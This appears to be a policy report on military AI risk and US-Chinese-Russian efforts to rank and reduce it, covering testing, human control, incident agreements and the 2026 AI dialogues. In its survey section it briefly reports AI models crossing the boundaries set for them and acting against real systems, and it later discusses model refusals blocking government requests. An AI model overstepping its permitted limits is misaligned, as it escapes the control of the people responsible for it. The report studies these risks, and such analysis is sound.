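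Individual estimates can differ far more. In 2024, 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and forecasters took part in three Carnegie Endowment workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. They read scenarios set in 2029 that began with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of escalation from each threshold to the next. The thresholds ran from 100 more deaths, through a nuclear alert and nuclear use in the region, to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one scenario involving China, their estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis recurred every second, the highest estimate implied an attack after about 11 seconds, while the lowest implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

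Yet the participants' answers produced a fairly consistent ranking of which steps to prevent. The researchers calculated by what percentage the chance of an attack on an American state would fall if the probability of a single step fell by 1%. In their model, this depends on the share of routes to such an attack, weighted by probability, that pass through that step, and not on the overall level of danger. One expert might give each of five steps a 10% chance, and another 1%. Their estimates of the chance of an attack would differ by a factor of 100,000, but if both expect a war to escalate one step at a time, they will agree that cutting the probability of any step by 1% cuts the chance of an attack by 1%.

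The steps near the top of the ladder mattered most on average, such as the one from American nuclear use to an attack on an American state, but participants struggled to suggest practical ways to prevent them. The researchers found that nuclear alerts early in a crisis were a more promising target. The estimates implied that if an opponent put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40–45% chance it would do so before another 100 people had died.

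This is the best evidence that experts can rank dangers without agreeing on their size, but the researchers acknowledge that their definition of the calculation favours the upper steps. Participants also didn't have to estimate routes that skipped thresholds, which may have biased the results. The workshops examined escalation in general, so the ranking doesn't show which uses of AI are most dangerous. A similar exercise could ask experts how an AI failure would change each step.

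For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners about AI between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the American government. They ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk. In the nuclear domain, they feared an accident more than a deliberate attack, and 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

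Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. They disagreed deeply, with a quarter of the answers below about 15% and another quarter above about 75%. But 96% agreed that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, so people can evidently agree on what to forbid without agreeing on how likely the risks are.

A survey like this measures opinion, mostly that of Americans. Chinese officers might well worry less about fast decisions and more about American software that hunts for their missiles. The answers may also date quickly. The same people might have given different figures in September, after several cases became public in July and August in which AI models crossed the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems. OpenAI disclosed one of these cases, a security incident that occurred while it was evaluating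 a model, six days after the survey closed.

Wargame players, unlike people answering a questionnaire, have to respond to an opponent. One team may send a signal it considers harmless and see the other treat it as an attack. Wargames can therefore add scenarios to a list and test guesses about a rival's reaction, which the engineering method omits. But the share of games that end in war isn't a probability of war, because it depends on the crisis and rules that the designers choose. In Payne's simulations, for example, escalation was often the way to win. The Carnegie Endowment suggests combining the two techniques by having wargame players estimate the chance of escalation as the game goes on. If one team thought the chance had fallen after its latest move and the other thought it had risen, that would reveal a misunderstanding worth studying, even if both estimates were poor.

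### Can rivals agree on a ranking?

Sun doubts that anyone can calculate the probabilities until there is more data on real failures. He considers maturity the most practical of Sisson's criteria, but warns that a technology that looks immature can suddenly come into use. He therefore proposes that governments deal first with systems close to deployment and keep monitoring the rest. In the numerical example, negotiators would begin with drone swarms and monitor AI early warning.

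The proposal lacks a rule for moving something off the watch list. Maven spread so fast in 2026 that even a yearly review might be too slow. A hybrid based on maturity could also delay action on the more serious hazard. Sun partly avoids this by treating some uses as special regardless of maturity. He wants humans in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying lethal targets, but would gradually let some surveillance and supply software run without constant supervision. Like the American engineers, he grades systems by the harm they could do and the control they have.

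Sun would use his proposed error logs to replace some of the guesswork about technical failures. He separates comprehensible errors, such as a flawed algorithm, poor data or a disconnected sensor, from incomprehensible ones, which come from opaque models or from systems whose learning nobody controls. After some years of logging, a system's owner might know how often it fails in normal use. The logs would be much less useful for estimating the chance of a crisis, which also depends on where the failure happens and who is watching.

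Kahl suggests that the United States and China develop a shared classification of failures and incidents, sorted by risk, number of scenarios and time. The two governments then wouldn't have to choose a single ranking method before they began. They could first look for hazards that rank high on all three lists and argue about the others later.

In a reply to Sisson, Xiao Qian, the other Chinese commentator, thinks the deeper obstacle is mistrust. Xiao connects the lack of an agreed method to Herz's security dilemma. American export controls, for example, are meant to protect national security, but China sees them as an attempt to hold back its development. Xiao considers rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward.

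Mistrust would distort a joint ranking even if the data were better. If China admitted that it most feared software that could find its mobile missiles, it would be telling the Pentagon where to invest. The United States might have the same worry about its submarines. Each government would also be tempted to rank the systems in which the other is ahead as high risks and to call its own systems safe.

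But trust may not have to come first. Kahl points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals at the height of the Cold War, when they hardly trusted each other. Xiao, who doesn't reject Sisson's approach, calls an academic, technically grounded discussion of a risk hierarchy a constructive starting point that could reduce misperceptions. On that view, two countries could begin to rank risks before they trust each other, and doing so might build a little trust.

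Sisson answers her commentators by claiming less for her model, writing that its goal is "not to prove or to predict". She thought much of the debate was either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to act on, so she simplified the subject to give both countries a common structure they could use for talks when political conditions allow.

This defence is reasonable, but it changes what a ranking can be used for. A list that helps two delegations talk may be a poor guide to spending, and a defence ministry that treated it as a forecast could test the wrong systems. Ranking is most useful if the delegations fill in their lists separately and then compare them. If the Americans put drone swarms first because accidents are likely, and the Chinese put early warning first because a launch would be catastrophic, they may still agree on how both systems work. If they also gave very different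 probabilities for the same accident, they could ask each other what they had assumed about the rival captain.

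## What can each state do by itself?

A government can start reducing the risks from its own systems without a rival's consent, whichever hazard it ranks first. It can have lawyers review a weapon before buying it, test it, restrict where and when it may act, train its operators, log its errors and keep a way to stop it. Each measure prevents only some failures.

### Legal review

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it reviews its weapons anyway. Its main directive on autonomy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires a legal review when the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous weapon.

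Lawyers check whether a weapon can be aimed at a particular military target and whether it would cause needless suffering. They need engineers to measure a drone's errors before they can judge whether it distinguishes soldiers from farmers. GC REAIM wants developers to build in legal compliance from the earliest stage. That makes sense, since a ministry that has already paid for a thousand drones will be reluctant to accept that they are unlawful.

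A lawful weapon can still start a crisis. The patrol boat in the Spratly case, for example, might pass a legal review and still aim its radar at the wrong ship. Software that only advises officers may never get a weapons review.

### What testers check

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether a system built to that specification does the job. If a navy specified software that recognises ships in daylight photographs, the Spratly boat could pass verification and still fail validation, because ships also sail at dusk.

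Engineers usually begin by testing the software on images or recordings that weren't in its training data. They then run it in simulation, where they can test a drone on thousands of simulated ships in an afternoon, and later put it on a real platform at a test range. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions while other people play the enemy. The Department of Defense requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", a search for unexpected behaviour, and monitoring after the weapon enters service. Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct faults that appear later.

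This process is good at finding faults that occur often under known conditions, but rare faults are much harder to find. Testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Simulators can run that many trials, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated enemy is.

### Why a good result may not hold in a war

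Even an accurate test result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program mislabels 0.1% of ships in clear daylight and 5% at dusk or in haze. If 90% of encounters on the test range happen in clear daylight, it mislabels about 0.6% of ships there. In a war where only 10% of encounters happen in clear daylight, the same program mislabels about 4.5%.

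*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler version of the problem. Engineers might train a weapon on many landscapes, including East Asian ones, but validate it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it does well in Europe, it can get worse in East Asia. This may go unnoticed because the engineers can't fully inspect how the model reaches its decisions.

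An enemy also looks for the conditions in which the software does worst. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, once had eight US Marines try to approach a robot without being detected. Engineers had spent days training the robot's software to detect people, but they had trained it on people walking. All eight Marines reached the robot undetected, including two who somersaulted across the ground, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed as a fir tree.

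Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results for each condition separately and by letting the people who play the enemy try anything. But they can't test against techniques they don't know about. Armed forces often save some jamming techniques for wartime, so the first weeks of a war between great powers would include interference that neither side had tested against.

### Why updates mean more tests

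Retraining a neural network can change its answer to any input, including ones it used to get right, so good test results for the old version are only weak evidence about the new one. By contrast, a test result for a conventional missile may hold for years, and engineers who replace a valve know which part they have changed.

The US Department of Defense requires checks that critical safety features still work after a weapon is changed. A new operating state, such as an added attack mode, needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a test of the whole system. Senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. These rules suit software with few operating states, but they are harder to apply to a retrained image classifier, which could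 make different mistakes even though its operating states are the same.

In January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that adds to the difficulty of testing. It calls for the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If testers needed 3,000 fresh trials for each model, they would have to run 100 a day.

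Slow updates are dangerous too. A force that froze its drone software for six months of testing might find that the enemy had changed its jamming in the meantime. As a compromise, the force could rerun all the old tests automatically after each update and start the new version on tasks where mistakes do less harm, such as summarising supply reports for a few weeks before it ranks any targets.

### Limits, training, logs and a way to stop

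Tests cover only some conditions, so a commander can try to use the system only in those conditions. A Department of Defense directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or seek operator input, but doesn't specify how long or how large these should be. A rule that let the Spratly boat identify ships only in daylight would have prevented the original error. But such limits don't help when the software makes a mistake within them, and false satellite-navigation signals could lead a boat out of its permitted area without its operator noticing.

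Operators also need to know what the system can't do. The directive requires the services to certify operators' training and requires weapons to show their status clearly. The results from West Point suggest that good training might reduce automation bias. Jeong and Yeo point out in *Preventing Blind Trust* that the United States and China could each expand such training without an agreement, and might signal goodwill by doing so. But training won't give an overworked officer more time or show her an option that the software has dropped. If the model changes every month, what she has learned about its weak points may also be out of date.

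States can use logs to find weak points that training and tests missed. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Near misses are worth recording because there are usually many more of them than accidents. American pilots have reported theirs confidentially to NASA since 1976, with some protection from penalties. Soldiers would probably report much less if they expected punishment. A neural network's "logic" is also hard to write down, so a log can hold the image, the software version and the confidence score without showing why the system made a mistake.

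The last measure is a way to stop the system. A stop command works only if it arrives in time:

Time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit < time until harm

If an operator needs four seconds to notice a fault, five to decide and one to send the command, she can't stop a drone that hits its target eight seconds after selecting it. Jamming might also block the command. A system that fast needs safe behaviour programmed in advance, such as breaking off the attack when the link fails.

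Withdrawing a system from service may be harder than stopping one attack. An army that relied on the Maven targeting system and lost confidence in it during a war couldn't find and train about 2,000 extra targeting staff in a week. To be able to manage without the system, it would have to keep practising some older methods in peacetime.

### What the United States kept and what it changed

A Pentagon directive requires approval from three senior officials before most new autonomous weapons enter formal development, and from three before they are fielded. Supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles, such as Phalanx, are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

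The directive's exclusions matter more for crises between great powers. It doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, so it leaves out the overreaching cyber defence in Jiang's scenario, an early-warning display and probably Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

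| American rule | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Kept in the 2023 directive, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update |
| Senior and legal reviews of autonomous weapons | Kept in the same directive |
| Independent operational testing | Kept, with about half the staff since 2025; the 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds |
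| Suppliers' limits on lawful military uses | The January strategy orders "any lawful use" terms in all AI contracts within 180 days |
| The 2024 national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and its guidance | Rescinded in June |

The January strategy describes military AI as a race and lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to be removed. The Department of War gave a monthly Barrier Removal Board the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, though Congress separately requires operational tests of major weapons programmes. The strategy also treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Its main measures of an AI project's success are speed of deployment, amount of use and effect on missions. A system could score well on all three even if it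 made a serious mistake once a year.

In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) was less one-sided. It called for faster adoption but also ordered common methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and an AI curriculum for staff, both within 120 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* noted protections against undetected flaws in models. But the memorandum also rescinded guidance that had forbidden agencies to use AI to take humans out of nuclear launch decisions. The Senate draft would ban AI launch decisions by law, though it wouldn't ban AI in nuclear targeting. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling for guardrails in the final bill.

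The memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office published a letter warning against a revision that shortens testing or weakens human judgment. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since finished it. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to what American policy requires.

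### British, Chinese and Russian practice

Britain's rules cover more than the American directive. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI across the armed forces, including decision-support software as well as weapons. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider policy calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this wording leaves a lot to the judgment of the people who apply it.

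Outsiders know far less about China and Russia, which publish no comparable rulebook. China told United Nations talks in 2022 that autonomous weapons are acceptable if humans always control them and can suspend them at any time. It hasn't explained how the PLA checks that a drone meets these conditions before it enters service. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. If Ukraine's account of the V2U drone is right, Russian rules allow a weapon that chooses its own targets. Either country may have strict internal procedures, but rivals who can't read those procedures have no reason to rely on them.

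### Can a supplier set limits?

Anthropic's contract terms were stricter than Directive 3000.09 because they ruled out lethal autonomous warfare altogether. The company's dispute with the Pentagon therefore tested whether a supplier can impose a limit that its government hasn't chosen.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that a military that depends on a private company's software in wartime can't let the company decide which operations go ahead. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. The June memorandum therefore required agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

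But a lawful use can still be a bad use of a particular model, and the developer may know the model's weaknesses better than the customer does. If a contract permits any lawful use, the developer cannot use its terms to prohibit lawful uses for which the model is poorly suited.

In practice, Anthropic had limited leverage. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and in May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The memorandum then ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations says the rule is widely seen as a response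 to the Anthropic case. The two courts reached different results, so they didn't settle the matter in the company's favour.

Refusals that a developer trains into a model can have a more direct effect than a contract, and Claude's refusals stopped some government requests. But they are a crude tool, because a model may be unable to tell an exercise from a real strike, and a refusal in the middle of a battle could get people killed. Suppliers can warn a government or prompt it to look for another product, but on this evidence they can't make up for a government's unwillingness to adopt rules.

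### When is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Governments often answer worries about military AI by promising to keep a human in the loop. Sun objects that human approval can be symbolic, which is one reason to doubt that promise. The phrase "human in the loop" also obscures changes in what a weapon does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the same loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may need human approval on one mission and attack by itself on another.

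Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a human in the loop. That phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023). The case for this standard is that people can exercise judgment before a weapon is launched. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over a desert that contains only enemy radars has made a considered decision, even though nobody approves the drone's final dive. And a ship attacked by 20 missiles might sink if its crew had to approve every defensive shot.

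Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. This criticism is fair, because a standard that can be adjusted to fit any weapon may not rule any out. The Senate draft would make the standard more specific by requiring that operators can supervise a system, receive adequate data about it, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. Jeong and Yeo report that Chinese participants in unofficial talks have begun to define "meaningful human control", a term their American counterparts don't use.

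An armed force can measure whether its officers' control is real, but not by the share of recommendations they approve. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. One officer approves all 1,000. Another rejects 18 of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects five of the right ones, so she approves 97.7%. Their approval rates are similar, but the first officer lets through 20 wrong targets and the second only two.

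Airport security uses a better test, in which X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag so that supervisors can count how many the screeners catch. An army could likewise plant false targets in exercises run at the pace it expects in war. It could also check whether officers can see the original data, and what happens to the careers of those who often refuse to approve targets. If officers catch few of the false targets, requiring a human in the loop isn't much of a safeguard.

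### Does competition wear down self-restraint?

All these measures require money or time, and a government may fear that its rival isn't doing the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that policymakers may resist regulating only their own forces because they don't want to lose an advantage. The January strategy is fairly direct evidence of this pressure. It is also public, so a Chinese official who wants to shorten the PLA's trials can quote it.

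The usual reply is that unreliable weapons also hurt the states that use them. In 2003, errors by the Patriot air defence system killed allied airmen, and a drone boat that accelerated off California threw an American captain into the sea. In a foreword to the GC REAIM report, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote of a shared interest in AI that remains reliable, partly because an opponent may manipulate it. An army that skipped its tests might discover only after a war had begun that the enemy can blind its drones.

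This reply is convincing for failures that harm the system's owner. Any navy wants software that recognises enemy warships. It has less reason to spend months fixing an error that would frighten a Chinese coast guard crew, and no reason to fix software that tracks another country's missile submarines perfectly, however much that threatens crisis stability. The timing of rewards also matters, because an official gets credit for fielding a system this year, while its worst fault may appear only in a war, which may never happen.

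Regular use can replace some testing. Under the strategy, operators are supposed to give feedback within days, which should expose faults that occur often in current operations. But this feedback can't show how a warning system and its users would behave in a nuclear crisis.

Some safeguards slow a military so little that competition with a rival is a poor reason to omit them. Programming an uncrewed boat to drift when it loses its communications link doesn't make it slower in a fight, and recording near misses doesn't delay a strike. Thorough testing is harder to maintain under competition because it can take months, and a government that expects its rival to field a similar weapon sooner has a real reason to cut it short.

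## What can rivals agree on without inspecting each other?

Two governments that both wanted longer testing could promise it to each other, but neither could check whether the other kept its word. Confidence-building measures are more promising because most of them work without inspections of laboratories or warships. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain that the Cold War measures rested on a shared interest between Washington and Moscow. Both accepted that war was possible, but wanted to avoid one that nobody had decided to start.

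Many of these measures work by making unusual behaviour stand out. Suppose a rival's ships make 100 close approaches in a tense month, and one of those approaches is the start of an attack. Each approach then has a 1% chance of being the attack. If an agreement stops 90 of the harmless approaches, captains face far fewer false alarms, and each remaining approach has a 10% chance of being the attack. But a drone boat that breaks the rule because of a software fault will also look ten times as dangerous as before. Rules of behaviour therefore work best when rivals also have a way to explain accidents to each other.

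### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker and Soviet warships scraped against each other on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. According to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The US Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, during a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. Its main rules were simple:

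- Ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and not manoeuvre in heavy traffic.
- Ships on surveillance duty had to keep a safe distance from the vessel they were watching.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship.
- Ships had to signal their intentions near each other and give warning when submarines were exercising nearby.
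- The navies had to exchange information about collisions and other incidents, and meet every year to review them.

Under the agreement, each captain could judge the other's compliance from his own bridge, so neither navy had to let anyone aboard. The agreement didn't limit the number of ships or weapons, or specify a "safe distance" in numbers.

It is hard to say how much the agreement changed. In 1985 John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, but relations had also improved for a time after 1972. Horowitz and Scharre write only of the agreement's "perceived success". Other governments evidently thought it worked, because eleven more NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

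The agreement also had gaps. It applied only outside territorial waters, so it didn't cover the two Soviet ships that deliberately bumped American warships off Crimea in 1988. And it couldn't stop a government that wanted to make a threat. In April 2016 two Russian attack jets flew low and close past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts.

Yet the agreement lasted, partly because naval officers ran it. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, notes that naval staffs negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention. Officers could then use the annual meetings to complain about a particular captain without involving their presidents. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two navies held one as recently as May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies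 Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). By the agreement's fiftieth anniversary a year later, Russia had invaded Ukraine. The delegations had toasted the fortieth anniversary together, but the Naval Historical Foundation did not expect them to do the same for the fiftieth, according to its article *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022).

### When a rule enforces itself

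The agreement also lasted because breaking it usually did a navy more harm than good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a close pass gives a navy intelligence worth 2 units but carries a 1% chance of a collision, which would mean a loss of 500. The average loss is 5, so the navy does better to keep its distance, whatever the other navy does. But if close passes also help push the other navy out of waters the first one claims, and this raises the gain from 2 to 10, the first navy does better to break the agreement.

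This may explain why similar agreements have worked less well between the United States and China. The two countries set up regular consultations on maritime safety in 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. China claims most of the South China Sea and objects to American surveillance near its coast. Beijing may therefore benefit from a close pass that frightens an American crew, whereas Moscow seldom did in mid-ocean.

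Rules also fail when new technology puts those who follow them at too great a disadvantage. Under the old law of naval warfare, a warship was supposed to stop a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. In the First World War, a submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Negotiators could make the same mistake with drones by, for example, requiring them to broadcast their positions at all times.

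An agreement can save lives even if rivals only partly keep it. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to restrain their forces along their disputed border. Their soldiers fought there anyway in 2020, but they mostly kept to the norm against using firearms, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths.

### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Its main attraction is that rivals can see how a drone behaves even though they can't see its code. If a rule required uncrewed boats to stay a kilometre away from crewed ships, for instance, each side could check compliance with radar alone. Horowitz and Scharre would also have the two militaries give notice of deployments in disputed areas and set up a way to consult about incidents,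 possibly a hotline.

A government could also announce rules on its own, such as that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. If every navy followed this rule, no autonomous ship would fire first, as long as none mistook a flare or a collision for a shot. A navy can install the rule on every ship overnight, faster than it could train sailors to follow it. But it can remove the rule just as quickly, and a rival would find out only at the next encounter.

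The navies of the United States, China and other Pacific countries already agreed on some rules in 2014, when they adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters. It advises commanders not to aim fire-control radars at ships they meet. Programming this rule into the Spratly patrol boat would have prevented it from aiming its radar, the most alarming thing it did. The code doesn't cover coast guards, though, so an agreement would have to go further to cover the Chinese cutter.

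Two other ideas look harder. Militaries could mark drones with lights, paint or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. But marking would be optional, so it would be useful only if states had good reasons to be honest. A drone may also switch between levels of autonomy during a flight. Governments could also keep autonomous systems out of the most dangerous areas. But several states tend to claim these areas, and a government might fear that keeping its systems out would weaken its claim.

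For nuclear forces, Horowitz and Scharre suggest a promise that humans will control every launch decision and a ban on uncrewed bombers or submarines that carry nuclear weapons and return to base. In 2021 they knew of no state that had deployed such a craft, which should make a ban easier. Russia has since tested Poseidon, which the ban might not cover because it is meant for a one-way trip, like a torpedo. A state that wanted a fully automatic version of Perimeter could refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.

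They also see a risk in helping a rival test its systems better. If the United States published good methods for finding faults in targeting software, the PLA's drones might have fewer accidents but also become more effective in a war. They suggest that states describe their testing procedures but withhold technical details.

### Kahl's list and what happens if someone cheats

In his reply to Sisson, Kahl says military AI is hard to observe because of a double-distinguishability problem. Outsiders struggle to tell military software from civilian software, and platforms that use AI from those that don't. He therefore looks for "no-regrets" steps that would be worth taking even without verification. These include shared incident categories, human authorisation of weapons in routine encounters, an exchange of documents about testing (but not code), notice of exercises with drone swarms, and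 a promise that neither side will use AI to fake or alter official messages. He would also expand the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to include a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

A broken promise does extra damage only if the other state had relied on it. A navy that accepts a rival's pledge of human authorisation but keeps its crews alert loses little if the pledge is false. The table below applies this test to the measures proposed by Kahl and by Horowitz and Scharre, and its ratings are judgements.

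| Measure | What a rival can observe | Trust needed | Extra cost if the other side breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared categories of incidents | Whether officials use them | Little | Almost none |
| Notice of drone exercises | Large exercises, by satellite or ship | Little | A scare that notice would have prevented |
| Distances and signals for uncrewed craft | Nearly everything, at each encounter | Little | Small, since the other navy can react at once |
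| A person authorises weapons in routine encounters | Whether a weapon fires, but not who approved it | Much | Small if crews stay alert |
| No AI-made fakes on crisis lines | A fake, if someone detects it | Some, less with good authentication | Severe if leaders believe the fake |
| No AI interference with NC3 | Some intrusions, but rarely whether AI carried them out | Much | Small if each side keeps defending its networks |
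| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Much | Small, since each side wants this control anyway |

The wording of a rule on announcing military exercises can affect whether anyone can check compliance. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, and outsiders could roughly count the troops. A threshold based on the number of drones using AI could not be checked this way, because nobody could count how many were. A rule requiring notice of any exercise with more than 100 uncrewed vehicles would cover some exercises with no AI, but a satellite could help to check it.

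The NC3 pledge is the most valuable item on the list and the hardest to check. Spies break into networks secretly, and a victim who discovers a break-in may not learn whether a person or a program directed it. The pledge could still matter inside each government, because an officer ordered to build such a program could point to the president's promise. It would be dangerous only if a government took it as a reason to spend less on protecting its own nuclear networks.

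### From unofficial talks to the nuclear statement

As early as February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, publicly called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and gave the 1972 agreement as an example. The Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University had begun four months earlier. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant R. David Edelman says the dialogue has rested on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Because it is unofficial, its members can explore ideas while both governments keep "total deniability", but nothing they agree on is binding.

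The dialogue's most concrete product is a pair of glossaries. American and Chinese experts each wrote their own definitions so that each side could see what the other meant by a term. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary in August 2024 and has since added ten terms. The glossary defines meaningful human control by three conditions: operators make informed and conscious decisions about using weapons, they know enough to judge whether an action is lawful, and the weapon is designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that they can control it.

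The American glossary also describes two ways an AI-powered crisis could be "out of control". In the first, governments can't quickly stop a technical chain reaction. In the second, governments have little confidence that they know which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side's escalation is deliberate. The second could happen even if every machine had stopped. None of these definitions is official policy, but negotiators could start from the glossaries.

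Official talks between the US and China on AI, including its military uses, began badly in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, called the attempt "shambolic" because the two sides hadn't agreed beforehand on what the meeting was for.

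A smaller and more successful step followed on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy was sensible, and diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. That made the statement easy to agree on, but it also means the statement probably changed little in either country's forces.

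The statement doesn't cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) calls for future talks to settle how much human control is necessary and to draw red lines for AI in nuclear and related systems. Little of that has happened. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS reported in May 2026 that the leaders hadn't discussed it in depth and that no talks had followed.

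### The agreements of 2026

Official interest revived because of a commercial model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it wouldn't release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors. This concern had more to do with the security of businesses such as banks and power companies than with military uses of AI.

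On 20 September Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) notes that Chinese state media mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". Four days later China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except for a few words.

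| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

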